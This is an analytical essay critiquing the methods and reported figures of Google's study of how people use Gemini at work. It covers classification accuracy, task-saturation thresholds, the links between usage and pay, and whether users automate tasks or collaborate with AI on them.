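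Pairs of annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.66 with each other. A majority vote is easier to agree with than a single person because it removes some individual errors, so the annotators' lower score doesn't mean that Gemini is better at the job. A fairer comparison treats Gemini as a fourth annotator. The average kappa between pairs then rises to 0.68, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. This suggests that Gemini labels cluster summaries about as consistently as another member of staff would.

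But the annotators read only summaries written by Gemini. If a summary mistakenly described a group of tax questions as contract review, the annotators and the labeling model would probably all agree on a legal occupation. This exercise therefore tests only the last step, while the artificial conversations test every step.

A kappa for exact tasks would mean very little with 18,797 tasks and 120 clusters. Google instead showed annotators another 120 work clusters with the labels already attached, and asked whether each label fit most of the activities or was close enough that the mismatch "would not significantly distort the economic interpretation". They approved 96.1% of the labels for major job groups, 92.8% for occupations and 85.8% for tasks. The paper describes them as in-house annotators in the main text but as "independent domain expert raters" in a note.

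### Why 22.6% and 85.8% can both be true

Suppose Gemini writes the tax request from an accountant's task and the system assigns it to a lawyer's task. The artificial test counts this as an error because it accepts only the original task. An annotator judges whether the match is defensible, and will probably find the lawyer's task reasonable for a summary about contracts and tax. Many O*NET tasks overlap in this way, since a lot of occupations involve preparing reports, reviewing documents or advising clients.

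The 22.6% figure makes the labels look worse than they are for some purposes, because a nearly correct label counts the same as a completely wrong one. But if Gemini's requests are easier to classify than real ones, the labels are less accurate on real requests than the figure suggests.

The approval rate has a different weakness, which is that annotators could approve every label even if the totals were wrong. An annotator might have accepted lawyer, accountant and business specialist equally readily for the tax cluster. If the system assigned a thousand such clusters to lawyers, annotators could approve them all, and ATLAS would still greatly overstate legal work and understate accounting. Accepting a label is also easier than coming up with one. For the major job groups, annotators approved 96% of Gemini's labels, but in the earlier exercise most of them had independently chosen the same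 label only 85% of the time. Google could have tested how readily they approved labels by mixing in some second-best or plainly wrong ones, but it reports no such check.

### Google's defense

Iscenko and colleagues warn against "over-relying on hyper-specific task analysis." They say the test results led them to focus on broad categories, and on whether a task appears in the data at all rather than how often.

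Broad categories help, since confusing two similar jobs doesn't affect the results by category when both belong to the same one. Counting only whether a task appears also helps, because it no longer matters whether the task had 5,000 conversations or 50,000. But a few mislabeled clusters can then add a task that nobody asked about. Google counts a task as used if at least 25 users appear to have asked about it, and every cluster has at least ten users, so three mislabeled clusters with no users in common would be enough. Mislabeling can also remove a task that people did ask about, by assigning its few clusters to other tasks. Google has not estimated how often either happens, so the net effect on its count of tasks is unknown.

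The team also argues that people have trouble classifying occupations. A 1983 study found that 17% of American workers disagreed with their employers about which of 11 major groups their occupation belonged to, and 42% disagreed about the detailed occupation. A 1992 study put the figures at 24% and 48%. The 28% error rate on the artificial test, which used 23 groups, seems more reasonable by comparison.

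The comparison shows how blurred the categories are even for people who know the job well. But a worker and an employer who disagree are at least describing the same person's job, while Google's system has only a summary of what somebody asked.

### The topic of a request and the job of the user

If the tax question came from a florist about to lease a shop, the label "accountant" might fit the question very well but would misidentify the person's job. None of Google's tests would detect this error. The annotators judged whether labels fit the content of clusters. In the artificial conversations, the model wrote each request as a worker in the chosen occupation might, so the topic and the job matched by design.

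People often use AI for tasks that belong to someone else's occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (2026), by Caroline Chin and Alex Martin Richmond of OpenAI, covers more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users who had stated their role at work. Of these messages, 61.5% concerned generic activities common to many occupations, such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned somebody else's. Among messages specific enough to point to an occupation, 43.5% therefore concerned an occupation other than the user's. The share was 77% for people in customer experience and 56% for people in legal jobs.

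Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be broadening people's roles, but they had no record of what the same people did before they had ChatGPT, and salespeople were already working with spreadsheets long before then. Some of the 43.5% may also be labeling errors, because a message that the classifier assigns to the wrong field looks the same as one from someone working outside their own field. The sample covers only eight occupation groups and isn't representative of US workers. Even if half of these apparent crossovers were mistakes, a message's topic would still be a poor guide to the person's job.

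Generic messages create a different problem. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that an O*NET task combines a basic activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph may be drafting a legal document, while a scientist who makes the same request may be writing up research. Without the occupation, the classifier can identify only the editing, so it chooses a task with "edit" in its name.

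This seems to happen on a large scale. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They account for 22% in the researchers' own survey, where workers first gave their occupation and then answered questions about its tasks. The survey is also limited because it relies on people's memory and covers at most ten tasks per occupation.

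Bick and colleagues could not include ATLAS because Google has not released its task-level data. Google's system lacks the same information, so it probably has the same problem to some degree. One sign of this is that use in ATLAS is very uneven. Among the tasks people use Gemini for, the mean number of interactions is more than five times the median. People may really use Gemini mostly for a few tasks, or the system may be assigning generic labels to other people's work, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

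Google's privacy rules prevent it from looking up who the user is, but researchers can sometimes record the person and the topic separately. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) does this for 1,764 organizations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, linking employees' job titles to about 17 million messages.

Without such a link, it is easy to mistake the topic of a conversation for the user's job. Yin and Ogut (2026) warn in *Who Uses AI?* that the people who use a chatbot are not a representative sample of workers. Yet they write that food preparation workers "generate only 0.7 percent of conversations" with Claude, when the underlying data measure the share of conversations that *resemble* food preparation tasks, so a cook who asked Claude to plan the staff rota would probably be counted as a manager.

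Iscenko and colleagues do the same when they write that workers in many manual and technical trades "are using AI on the job". A taxi driver whose car wouldn't start before a shift could have asked about testing and rewiring it, and ATLAS would have counted the driver as a mechanic, though mechanics may well have sent most of the conversations about those tasks.

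## How many jobs and tasks AI reaches, and whose

The study's best-known results come from counting users after each cluster has been matched to a task and an occupation. An occupation counts as reached if the sample includes at least 50 users worldwide with conversations about its tasks. A task counts as covered if the sample includes at least 25 users with conversations about it. Iscenko and colleagues call the share of an occupation's tasks that are covered its task saturation.

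### The results

Of the 761 occupations in the US employment statistics that the team used, 68% (about 517) had at least 50 Gemini users in the sample. These occupations account for 88.4% of US civilian employment because they have, on average, three to four times as many workers as the rest. This is partly because larger occupations reach 50 users more easily. If one in 10,000 workers in every occupation appeared in the sample, an occupation with a million workers would have 100 users and meet the threshold, while one with 100,000 workers would have 10 and fall short, despite using Gemini at the same rate.

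In their blog post, Google's Iscenko and Strand kept the 68% but rounded 88.4% to 90%, and Strand told Axios that Gemini usage covered 70% of jobs. The rounding does little harm, but "jobs" is confusing because most people would take it to mean positions that individuals hold rather than titles on a list. The paper also mentions "over 800 occupations", which is more than the full list of 761. That number must come from the longer O*NET list, presumably with a lower bar for inclusion.

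About 20% of O*NET's tasks, or some 3,800, had at least 25 users. The team used O*NET's finer list of 923 occupations to see how these tasks are spread. In 29% of the occupations, no task reached 25 users. Among the other 71%, median task saturation was 21%.

| Share of the occupation's tasks with at least 25 users | Share of occupations | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
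| A quarter or more | About 30% | 44–50% |
| Half or more | 11% | 26–31% |
| Three-quarters or more | 3% | 9–10% |

The employment figures are ranges because the government counts workers in broader occupations than O*NET describes. Registered nurses, for example, have one employment total, but O*NET has separate entries for some kinds of nurse, such as critical care nurses. If only some of these entries had a quarter of their tasks covered, registered nurses would count toward the 50% but not the 44%.

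Gemini use looks deeper when occupations are weighted by employment. Nearly half of American workers are in occupations where people use Gemini for at least a quarter of the tasks, though these make up only about 30% of occupations. (For Claude, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, put that share of occupations at about 36%.) The 21% median gives midwives the same weight as market research analysts, however many people work as either. It also excludes occupations at zero, which would lower it. The median across American workers, including those in occupations at zero, would be at most a quarter, though perhaps not much less.

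### An occupation with twenty tasks

O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. Suppose that in an occupation with 20 tasks, four have 9,000, 400, 60 and 26 users in the sample, three have 24, 18 and 12, and the other thirteen have none. Four of the 20 tasks have at least 25 users, so the occupation's task saturation is 20%, close to the median that Google found.

Saturation counts the task with 26 users the same as the one with 9,000. It would still be 20% if the most popular task dropped to 30 users, or if the 9,000 became 900,000. In the actual data, a covered task at the 90th percentile has more than nine times as many Gemini interactions as the median one.

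An occupation can be reached without having any covered tasks. If ten of its tasks had ten different users each, it would have 100 users, twice the number needed to count as reached, but a saturation of zero. An occupation with 30 users on one task and none on the others would have a saturation of 5% but would not count as reached. The 68% and the 29% don't add up to 100% partly for this reason and partly because they come from different lists of occupations.

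### What 21% does not mean

The 21% figure can't be read as a share of working time, because O*NET has no data on how many hours a task takes. According to *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which builds an index of the work that people could delegate to AI, O*NET asks workers how important each task is and how often they do it, from yearly or less to hourly or more. The four covered tasks in the example could take thirty hours of a forty-hour week, or only two. A worker may also use Gemini for just one minute of an afternoon spent on a covered task.

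The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that time spent using it made up only 6.3% of all work hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users work about as many hours as other workers, they spend roughly 14% of their working time using it.

Iscenko and colleagues checked whether Gemini use is concentrated in minor tasks. They weighted each task by O*NET's importance rating, so a task rated 5 counted four times as much as one rated 2, and a task rated 1 did not count. The distribution of saturation hardly changed. However, an important task, such as signing off a building as safe, may take very little time.

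The 21% figure is most often misread as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI. Axios reported it that way, attributing the claim to Strand, and a Ukrainian news site that drew on Axios repeated it. ATLAS can't show this, because Google doesn't know which users work in which occupation and can't follow one person across all their tasks at work. In an occupation with 20 tasks, saturation could be 20% if just 100 people used Gemini for one task each, with 25 people on each of four tasks. Each of them would be using it for 5% of the occupation's tasks, and their colleagues, perhaps a million of them, might not use it at all.

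The 21% isn't a share of jobs at risk either, because ATLAS counts only what people already use Gemini for. Estimates of risk usually start from exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it. A 2024 study cited by Iscenko and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of US workers. Exposure and use can differ a great deal because, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out, a task that looks suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or exact execution.

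A person may still have to do nearly all of a covered task, such as a brake test that a mechanic asks AI about. But AI could take over most of a proofreader's work at only 5% saturation if one of the job's 20 tasks takes up most of the week.

### How the figure moves with the method

The 25 users have to appear in the sample, which contains only a small part of all Gemini use. Google hasn't published the sampling rate, but as a rough guess, if the Gemini app's 900 million monthly users each had two conversations during the fortnight, the five million conversations sampled would be one in 360. The 25 users would stand for about 9,000 people. This is still a low bar for calling a task covered, since 9,000 people would be only 0.3% of an occupation with three million workers worldwide.

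Google could therefore raise the 21% just by sampling more conversations, even if people worked exactly as they do now. In the occupation with 20 tasks, doubling the sample would roughly double each task's users. The tasks with 24 and 18 users would then pass, and saturation would rise from 20% to 30%. The larger sample might also reveal users for some of the thirteen tasks that seemed to have none, since Google discards clusters with fewer than ten.

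Changing the threshold has a similar effect. With a minimum of ten users instead of 25, seven of the 20 tasks would pass and saturation would be 35%. With a minimum of 100, it would be 10%. Some minimum is reasonable because a task with two or three apparent users could easily be a labeling error, but 25 is not a natural boundary. The paper gives no results for other thresholds, so readers cannot tell how sensitive the real figure is to this choice.

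Labeling errors can create or hide covered tasks, and they can also make AI appear to reach occupations it doesn't. These errors probably fall mostly on occupations similar to the right one, as they did in Google's tests. If 1% of the sample's roughly six million work interactions were mislabeled and spread evenly over all 1,016 occupations, each would receive about 60 of them, possibly enough to make almost every occupation count as reached. About a third of occupations remain below 50 users, so the errors can't be spread that evenly.

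Saturation also depends on how O*NET divides up work. Among occupations with any covered tasks, university teachers of English language and literature have some of the lowest saturation, along with midwives, kindergarten teachers, and special education teachers in preschools and middle schools. English professors probably have more use for a system that reads and writes than this suggests, and their figure is probably low because O*NET lists university teachers separately by subject, though many of their tasks, such as preparing a syllabus or grading, are nearly the same. If a professor asks for help with a grading scheme and doesn't mention the subject, Gemini has to pick one, and the request may be counted under a different subject. The same problem affects special education teachers, whom O*NET lists separately by age group.

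Some of these choices make AI's reach look too small. The sample leaves out Google's business products and everything people do with ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, and including them would mostly add tasks. So 21% is a poor estimate of how far AI in general has spread, though it would be more useful for measuring change if Google keeps the method fixed. If the next version of ATLAS reports 30%, readers will need to know whether the sample grew or Google added products before concluding that AI use has deepened.

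### How many workers use AI

AI has reached occupations with 90% of US employment, but a much smaller share of workers say in surveys that they use it regularly. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, also for Gallup, reported shares of 10% and 23% a year earlier.

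Broader definitions of use give higher figures. A Gallup survey of 23,717 people, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, found that half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally in February 2026. The GenAI Adoption Tracker's figure rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a lower figure of 28% for use at least once a week, from a two-year study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups. The figures differ partly because some surveys cover AI in general and others only generative AI, and because only some count a person who used it twice last year.

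Google's own survey with the polling company Ipsos found that 40% of US workers used AI at work at least casually, and that only 5% had redesigned significant parts of their work around it. Fortune (2026) reported that 53% of the workers who didn't use AI thought it did not apply to what they do. Many of them must work in occupations that ATLAS counts as reached, since 50 users anywhere in the world are enough for an occupation to count.

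The nearest comparison for individual tasks is *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by the research group Epoch AI. It asked about ten common tasks. Among workers who do a given task, the share who used AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. It was 46% for analyzing data and 39% for reading work documents. ATLAS would presumably count all ten tasks as covered, even if only a few thousand people in the world used AI for them. Epoch AI chose tasks typical of knowledge work, so its percentages would be too high for the O*NET list as a whole.

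### Pay and education

To compare occupations of different sizes, Iscenko and colleagues divided the number of US conversations about each occupation's tasks by the number of Americans who work in it. They call the result usage intensity. They then estimated how it varies with median pay and the share of workers with at least a bachelor's degree, giving larger occupations more weight.

An occupation with 1% higher median pay has 2.68% more conversations per worker. One that pays 10% more has about 29% more, and one that pays twice as much has about 6.4 times as many. The margin of error is fairly wide: the 95% range for the 2.68 figure is roughly 1.9 to 3.4.

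Better-paid occupations also employ more graduates, who may use AI more whatever they earn. Among occupations with the same share of graduates, 1% higher pay went with 1.86% more use, so double the pay went with about 3.6 times as much. At the same level of pay, each additional percentage point of graduates went with 0.76% more use. Together, pay and education account for about a third of the variation between occupations, so occupations with similar pay and education still differ a lot in how much people use Gemini for their tasks.

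Gemini conversations skew toward better-paid occupations. Median pay is $62,252 when occupations are weighted by employment and $82,919 when they are weighted by number of Gemini conversations. Weighting by the amount of text instead raises it to $86,157, because conversations about better-paid occupations tend to be longer.

These amounts are averages of the median pay in each occupation, not the earnings of the median worker or the median Gemini user. Imagine an economy with 30 cashiers, whose median pay is $40,000, and 10 analysts, whose median pay is $100,000. Weighted by employment, the average is $55,000. If 10 conversations concern cashiers' work and 30 concern analysts' work, the average weighted by conversations is $85,000. Google doesn't know what any user earns, and the paper's figures cover only occupations with some Gemini use. The paper's summary nevertheless compares the $83,000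 with a figure labeled the "true employment-weighted national median".

Treating the topic of a conversation as the user's occupation may also make the relationship between usage and pay look stronger than it is. Usage intensity compares the number of conversations about accounting, for example, with the number of accountants, so a florist who asks Gemini about tax on a lease raises the figure for accountants rather than florists. People have good reason to ask about what well-paid specialists know, because those specialists are expensive to hire. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out occupations with no observed use. Many of these are low-paid, so including them would probably make the relationship stronger.

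Surveys show a similar pattern without inferring people's jobs from the topic. Kemp found that AI use was more common among knowledge workers, for example in technology and professional services, than among frontline staff. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reported for Gallup that workers who use AI are more likely to already hold quality jobs. So better-placed workers do seem to use AI more, even if 2.68 doesn't accurately measure the difference. Whether this will widen pay gaps depends on what using AI does for the people who use it.

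### The most and least represented occupations

Iscenko and colleagues also compared each occupation's share of US Gemini conversations with its share of US employment. The share of conversations most exceeds the share of employment for occupations including software developers, network administrators, and analysts in finance and market research. It falls furthest short for cashiers, shop salespeople, fast-food and counter staff, and aides who provide health or personal care at home. Because the ranking subtracts one share from the other, large occupations are more likely to appear at the bottom. An occupation with 0.1% of employment can fall short by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if its share of conversations is zero.

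The largest occupations that don't pass Google's privacy thresholds are food preparation workers, fast-food cooks, dining room attendants and bartender helpers, and short-term substitute teachers. Most of these are unsurprising, since a chatbot can do little to help someone clear tables. The absence of substitute teachers is harder to explain, because they have to teach unfamiliar lessons at short notice. Perhaps many ask Gemini for help, but a request for a lesson plan looks the same whether it comes from a substitute or a permanent teacher, and Google's system could easily attribute it to a permanent one.

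The 29% of occupations with no covered tasks include stockers and order fillers, refuse collectors, miscellaneous assemblers, and police and sheriff's patrol officers. Some police officers may still use AI. The study may count an officer who asks Gemini to tidy up a report under another occupation, and an officer whose department has bought an AI tool may never need Gemini for reports.

These occupations differ from the rest mainly in their physical work, with a larger share of manual tasks and a smaller share of cognitive ones. Across all of O*NET, 28% of tasks are manual and 22% are interpersonal, meaning they depend on dealing with people. In the Gemini data, manual tasks account for only about 5% of work interactions and interpersonal tasks for about 9%. Cognitive tasks make up roughly half of the O*NET list but 86% of the interactions.

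The occupations that account for the most work interactions are rather different outside rich countries. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations account for 9.4% of work interactions in the 38 mostly high-income members of the OECD and 15.9% elsewhere, where graphic designers and photographers are especially prominent. Data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks and typists also have larger shares outside the OECD, while financial analysts, software developers and human resources specialists have larger shares within it. The team suggests that office work may differ between richer and poorer economies. Some of the difference could also reflect which Google products people use in each place. The gap in programming is probably wider than the data show, because Google could not classify API requests from most of Europe.

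### Mechanics, electricians and photographs

Several occupations with more manual tasks than the median still show a lot of Gemini use, including electrical and electronics repairers (25% of tasks are manual), computer support specialists (19%), and shipping, receiving and inventory clerks (18%). In the median occupation, 12.5% of tasks are manual.

Most of this use is for the non-manual parts of the job. About 44% of industrial machinery mechanics' tasks are manual, but the thousands of uses that Iscenko and colleagues found for them involve analyzing test results and error messages. For example, a mechanic can ask Gemini what the error code on a stopped packaging line means before opening the machine. Car mechanics are an exception, since many of the conversations linked to their work are about manual tasks.

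Strand told Axios that the researchers found more use of AI in blue-collar work than they had expected, such as electricians looking for wiring diagrams and auto repair workers looking for engine maps. These workers also tend to use images and video more. Conversations about car mechanics' tasks involve images or video more than twice as often as work conversations do on average.

It is less clear what those images are. The paper describes mechanics who inspect parts for wear, which suggests that they photograph a worn belt or a corroded connector and ask about it. But the blog post describes this kind of use as "using AI to create images or video", which mechanics seem unlikely to need unless it includes drawing wiring diagrams. The researchers could not look at the images because Google's dataset records whether an interaction involved one but leaves out attached files. Sending photographs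 seems the likelier explanation for most of this use.

According to the paper's summary, nearly a third of "heavily physical occupations" show no observed AI use. This figure seems to be the 29% from the main analysis, which applies to all occupations. Because occupations without covered tasks tend to be more physical, the share among heavily physical occupations must be higher than 29%, possibly much higher. Google's evidence that AI has reached manual work is strongest for repair and technical trades, where much of the job is working out what is wrong. Google has much less evidence for stockers, assemblers and kitchen staff, who far outnumber mechanics.

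## Whether people asked AI to do the task or to help with it

Task saturation counts a mechanic who asks what an error code means the same as a clerk who gets back a finished mailing list, so it doesn't measure how much of a task people leave to AI. Iscenko and colleagues tried to measure this by labeling what users wanted from Gemini, and the headlines' claim that AI is "helping" workers is based on those labels.

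### The five labels

The team uses five labels for intent, the role a user wants AI to play in a task. The examples below are all about someone who has to write a monthly sales report.

| Label | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task automation | The whole task, or a major part of it, from start to finish | Pastes in the month's figures and asks for the finished report |
| Partial drafting and generation | A substantial draft, template or component that still needs a lot of editing, more data or a place in something larger | Asks for a report with gaps where the figures will go |
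| Review and refinement | Editing or checking of something a person made | Pastes in a finished report and asks whether the text matches the totals |
| Ideation and strategy | A partner to think with | Discusses what might explain a fall in sales |
| Information retrieval and learning | Facts or instructions | Asks how to add up sales by region in a spreadsheet |

"Collaborative use" is a very broad category because it combines the last four labels. It includes someone who gets a three-page draft from Gemini and someone who asks what a word means. In their blog post, Iscenko and Strand illustrate it with ideation, strategy, information retrieval and learning. They leave out drafting and review, in which AI writes or changes part of the work, although drafting comes first in the paper's list of main uses in non-routine cognitive work.

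Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model that matched clusters to tasks, also assigned the intent labels. It received each cluster's summary, occupation and O*NET task, and picked the one label that best described AI's role in that task. Every conversation in the cluster counted under that label.

### Routine and non-routine work

Iscenko and colleagues report intent separately for different types of task. They use Autor's scheme of routine and non-routine work, from a 2025 working paper with Neil Thompson. Copying amounts from receipts into a ledger is routine because someone could write a full set of rules for it, while designing an advertising campaign is non-routine. The scheme also separates cognitive tasks from manual and interpersonal ones.

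| Type of task | Share of O*NET tasks | Share of work interactions | Share labeled automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 35% | 65% | Under 10% |
| Routine cognitive | About 15% | About 21% | Over 25% |
| Interpersonal | 22% | About 9% | Lower than in non-routine cognitive work |
| Manual | 28% | About 5% | Lower than in non-routine cognitive work |

(The routine cognitive shares in the first two columns are what remains after subtracting the others.)

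People use Gemini most for the non-routine cognitive tasks that earlier software could not do. But they are much more likely to hand over a whole task when it is routine cognitive work, the kind that computers have long taken over.

In interpersonal work, people mostly want drafts, ideas and information. Common tasks include dealing with employee relations issues and planning classroom activities. In manual work, they overwhelmingly want facts or instructions, for example on testing a vehicle or installing computer equipment. The finding about manual work is easy to believe, since a chatbot can't do physical tasks.

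### What the 10% refers to

The most widely repeated figure is the one for non-routine cognitive work, though reports often omit that restriction. A Japanese headline, ケータイ Watch's *グーグルがGeminiの1500万件データを分析、職場での自動化は10パーセント未満と判明* (2026), puts automation in the workplace as a whole at under 10%. Axios kept the restriction. The mistake may come from Google's blog post, where Iscenko and Strand write that less than 10% of "those interactions" automate tasks. The preceding sentence is about non-routine cognitive tasks, but the paragraph opens with a claim about all AI use at work, so a quick reader could easily take "those" to mean all of it.

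The text of the paper gives the automation shares only as "less than 10%" and "more than a quarter", which allow a rough estimate of the overall share. Routine cognitive work makes up about 21% of work interactions, so if a quarter of it is automation, it adds a little over 5 percentage points to the overall share. Non-routine cognitive work can add at most 6.5 points (10% of 65%), and interpersonal and manual work at most 1.4. If "more than a quarter" means less than a third, the overall share is between 5% and 15%.

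Automation probably made up a little over 10% of all conversations. The total would pass 10% if the share in non-routine cognitive work were above 7.3%, even if no interpersonal or manual conversations were automation. That share probably is above 7.3%, because people who write "less than 10%" usually mean something like 8 or 9.

The misreport does harm mainly by hiding the result for routine cognitive work, since the difference between 9% and 12% hardly matters to anyone's job. Routine cognitive work accounts for about a fifth of work interactions and probably close to half of the automation, and its result is the most relevant one for anyone worried about clerical jobs.

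### One label for 27 conversations

Google's system clusters interactions by subject, with an average of about 27 in each cluster, so people who want different amounts of help with the same task are likely to be grouped together.

Suppose 27 people ask Gemini about product descriptions for an online shop. Ten want finished text to publish, twelve want a draft to adapt to the shop's style, and five want corrections to their own text. Drafting is the most common request, so Gemini would probably label the cluster as partial drafting. The ten requests for the whole task, 37% of the cluster, would then count as collaborative. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster may contain several intents, but do not estimate how often this happens or how much it changes the result.

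The error can also go the other way. If 14 of the 27 wanted a finished text, all 27 would probably count as automation. But when automation is uncommon, it can be an overlooked minority in many more clusters than it can be an overcounted majority.

Suppose that 9% of conversations in non-routine cognitive work are in clusters labeled automation, but that users asked AI to do the whole task in only six in ten of those conversations. Counting them all as automation would overstate its share by 3.6 percentage points. If users also asked for the whole task in 4% of the conversations in all the other clusters, the two errors would cancel out. If they did so in 10%, the true share would be about 14.5%, and if they did so in 20%, it would be nearly 24%.

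This problem alone would be much less likely to hide an automation majority. Automation could account for half of all conversations in non-routine cognitive work only if users asked AI to do the whole task in nearly half of the conversations in the other clusters. Automation would then be the most common request in most of these clusters, and Gemini should have labeled them that way.

The length of conversations is some independent evidence that people collaborate with Gemini at work. In every region and income group, they go back and forth with it more often in work conversations than in others. Someone who hands over a whole task has less reason to keep replying, though a long exchange can also mean that Gemini's first attempts at the whole task were bad.

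### What Gemini had to go on

Google's summaries keep only what helps to match a conversation with a task, partly to protect privacy, so they may leave out the details needed to label intent. For example, "Preparing descriptions of outdoor furniture for an online catalog" is enough to identify the occupation, but not to tell whether people wanted a finished catalog, a first draft or some advice on style.

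When a summary doesn't show whether people wanted AI to do the task or help with it, Gemini still has to choose a label. Because it is also given the O*NET task, it may rely on what people usually want from AI in tasks of that kind. For example, it might assume that people would hand over "enter data from source documents" completely but talk through "develop a marketing strategy". If Gemini labels clusters this way, the contrast between routine and non-routine work will partly reflect the model's assumptions.

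Errors in classifying tasks by type would have the opposite effect, making the contrast look smaller than it is. In Google's test on artificial conversations, the chosen task was of the right type only 70% of the time. Suppose three in ten of the conversations counted as routine cognitive were really non-routine, and one in ten of those counted as non-routine cognitive were really routine. If Google measured automation shares of 27% for routine and 9% for non-routine, the true shares would be 36% and 6%. We can't tell from the published figures which of these two distortions is larger.

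The matched task also affects the label more directly, because the definitions compare what the user wants with what the task requires. In one of the team's examples, the matched task is to prepare tax returns and the user wants specific transactions verified. Iscenko and colleagues count this as partial drafting, since the return still has to be completed. If Gemini had matched the conversation to a bookkeeping task such as checking entries for accuracy, the request would have counted as automation, because it would have covered the whole task.

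Gemini found the exact task for fewer than a quarter of the artificial clusters, so it must often compare requests with the wrong task. Even with the right task, the example is debatable. Verifying the transactions could reasonably count as doing a major part of the tax return preparation from start to finish, which fits the team's definition of automation.

A related problem arises when a routine chore is part of a non-routine task. An analyst who has Gemini put three years of accounts into one table has handed over that whole chore. But the listed task might be analyzing a company's finances, which is non-routine and only partly involves making the table. ATLAS would probably count this as partial drafting in non-routine cognitive work. If a junior colleague used to make such tables for the analyst, that colleague has lost some work, yet the conversation adds to the evidence that AI is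 collaborative.

### When a draft is most of the work

Suppose the monthly sales report normally takes five hours: one to collect the figures, three to write and one to check. If Gemini drafts the text and the writer spends half an hour editing it, the report takes two and a half hours. This is partial drafting, because the writer still has to add the figures and revise the text, but it halves the working time.

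Automation may save very little time. If the listed task is typing letters, a clerk who has Gemini write one short form letter has automated the task and saved perhaps ten minutes. The labels describe how complete the requested product is, but an employer deciding how many people to hire cares about how many hours of work remain.

Whether a task counts as automation or drafting also depends on what the user does with the answer afterward. A press release is a draft if the user rewrites half of it, but Gemini has done nearly all the writing if the user sends it out unchanged, even though the request might have been the same in both cases. Google's model estimates from a summary how much editing an answer will need, without any data on how much editing the user did.

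The guess can be wrong in both directions. Some people ask for a finished text, find it useless and write their own. Others ask for a "rough draft" out of caution or habit and then use every word. Nobody knows which group is larger, but the second should grow as models improve, because people are more likely to use a draft unchanged when it needs less correction. The share of requests labeled as drafting could then stay the same from year to year while people did less and less of the work.

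Other researchers define automation differently. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic classified 43% of Claude use as automation, counting requests that Claude fulfilled with minimal human involvement. That could include many drafts that users accept immediately.

### What a chat window and the API can show

A chat window limits how much of a job people can hand over. The user has to describe the task, supply the material, read the answer and put it where it belongs. A property manager can ask Gemini to write a reply to a tenant's complaint, but someone still has to notice the complaint and send the reply. The manager could ask an AI agent connected to the company's email to handle all complaints of a certain kind. The sample leaves out paid API content and most of Google's business tools, so some of the apparent preference for collaboration may be a result of which products were included.

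The API data may not make up for this, although Iscenko and colleagues included it partly for its "high relevance for automation". Google's API records treat every request separately, and programs often divide a job into steps. For example, a program that answers insurance claims might use Gemini to find the policy number in a letter, then to decide what kind of damage the customer describes, and then to write two paragraphs of the reply. These are three interactions in ATLAS, and each produces a component that the program has to combine with others. By the definitions, all three could count as partial drafting, even if no employee ever reads the claim.

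Gemini can recognize a whole task when a simple program completes it in a single request, such as turning a list of features into a finished product description. But the more fully a company builds AI into its work, the more likely it is to split that work into small requests. The labels fit those requests less well, which is a serious weakness in a measure of automation.

The paper reports intent by type of task but not by product. Separate figures for the chats and the API would be among the most useful additions Google could make, especially since almost all API requests count as work. A low automation share in chats would mean that people tend to stay involved when they are already at the screen. A low share in the API would be more surprising, and could mean that the labels don't detect automation by software.

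### No test of the intent labels

Google tested several of its other labels, but the paper's appendix includes no test of the intent labels, either on artificial conversations or with human annotators. The result in most of the headlines therefore has no known error rate.

Google already had most of what such a test would need. The team could have told Gemini to ask for the whole task in some of the artificial work requests it wrote, a draft in others and a correction in the rest. The annotators who chose job groups could also have chosen intents. If they had often disagreed about what counts as a draft, that would have shown that the boundary is unclear even to people. However, annotators who saw only the summaries would lack the same information as Gemini, so a good test would also need complete conversations. Google could have taken these from WildChat, as it did to check its work sorter.

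Iscenko and colleagues call their method "a preliminary attempt" and say that the findings "should not be considered definitive". They write that the intent classifier could be more sophisticated. They also say that they cannot see what people do outside Gemini, so they cannot tell how much of the larger piece of work AI completes.

Google's researchers call AI use at work "overwhelmingly collaborative" in the abstract and refer to "the vast majority" of use in the executive summary, but in the closing discussion they write only that a majority "seems to be" collaborative. The evidence best supports this last version. If a request for a substantial draft counts as collaboration, most use would still be collaborative even if a good many of the labels were wrong. The claim that use is "overwhelmingly" collaborative depends on the labels being nearly right, which nobody has checked.

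### Automating a task and automating a job

Iscenko and colleagues argue that automating a task isn't the same as automating a job. Their argument doesn't depend on the labels, and it would still apply if the automation share were 40%. But if we can learn so little about jobs from the share of automated tasks, a low share can't be very reassuring either.

The argument is also weakest where Google found the most automation. A sales manager who hands the monthly report to AI still has plenty of other work, while a data entry keyer may spend most of the week on similar routine cognitive tasks. If AI takes over one of these tasks, it can probably take over several others, leaving less work to justify keeping the job.

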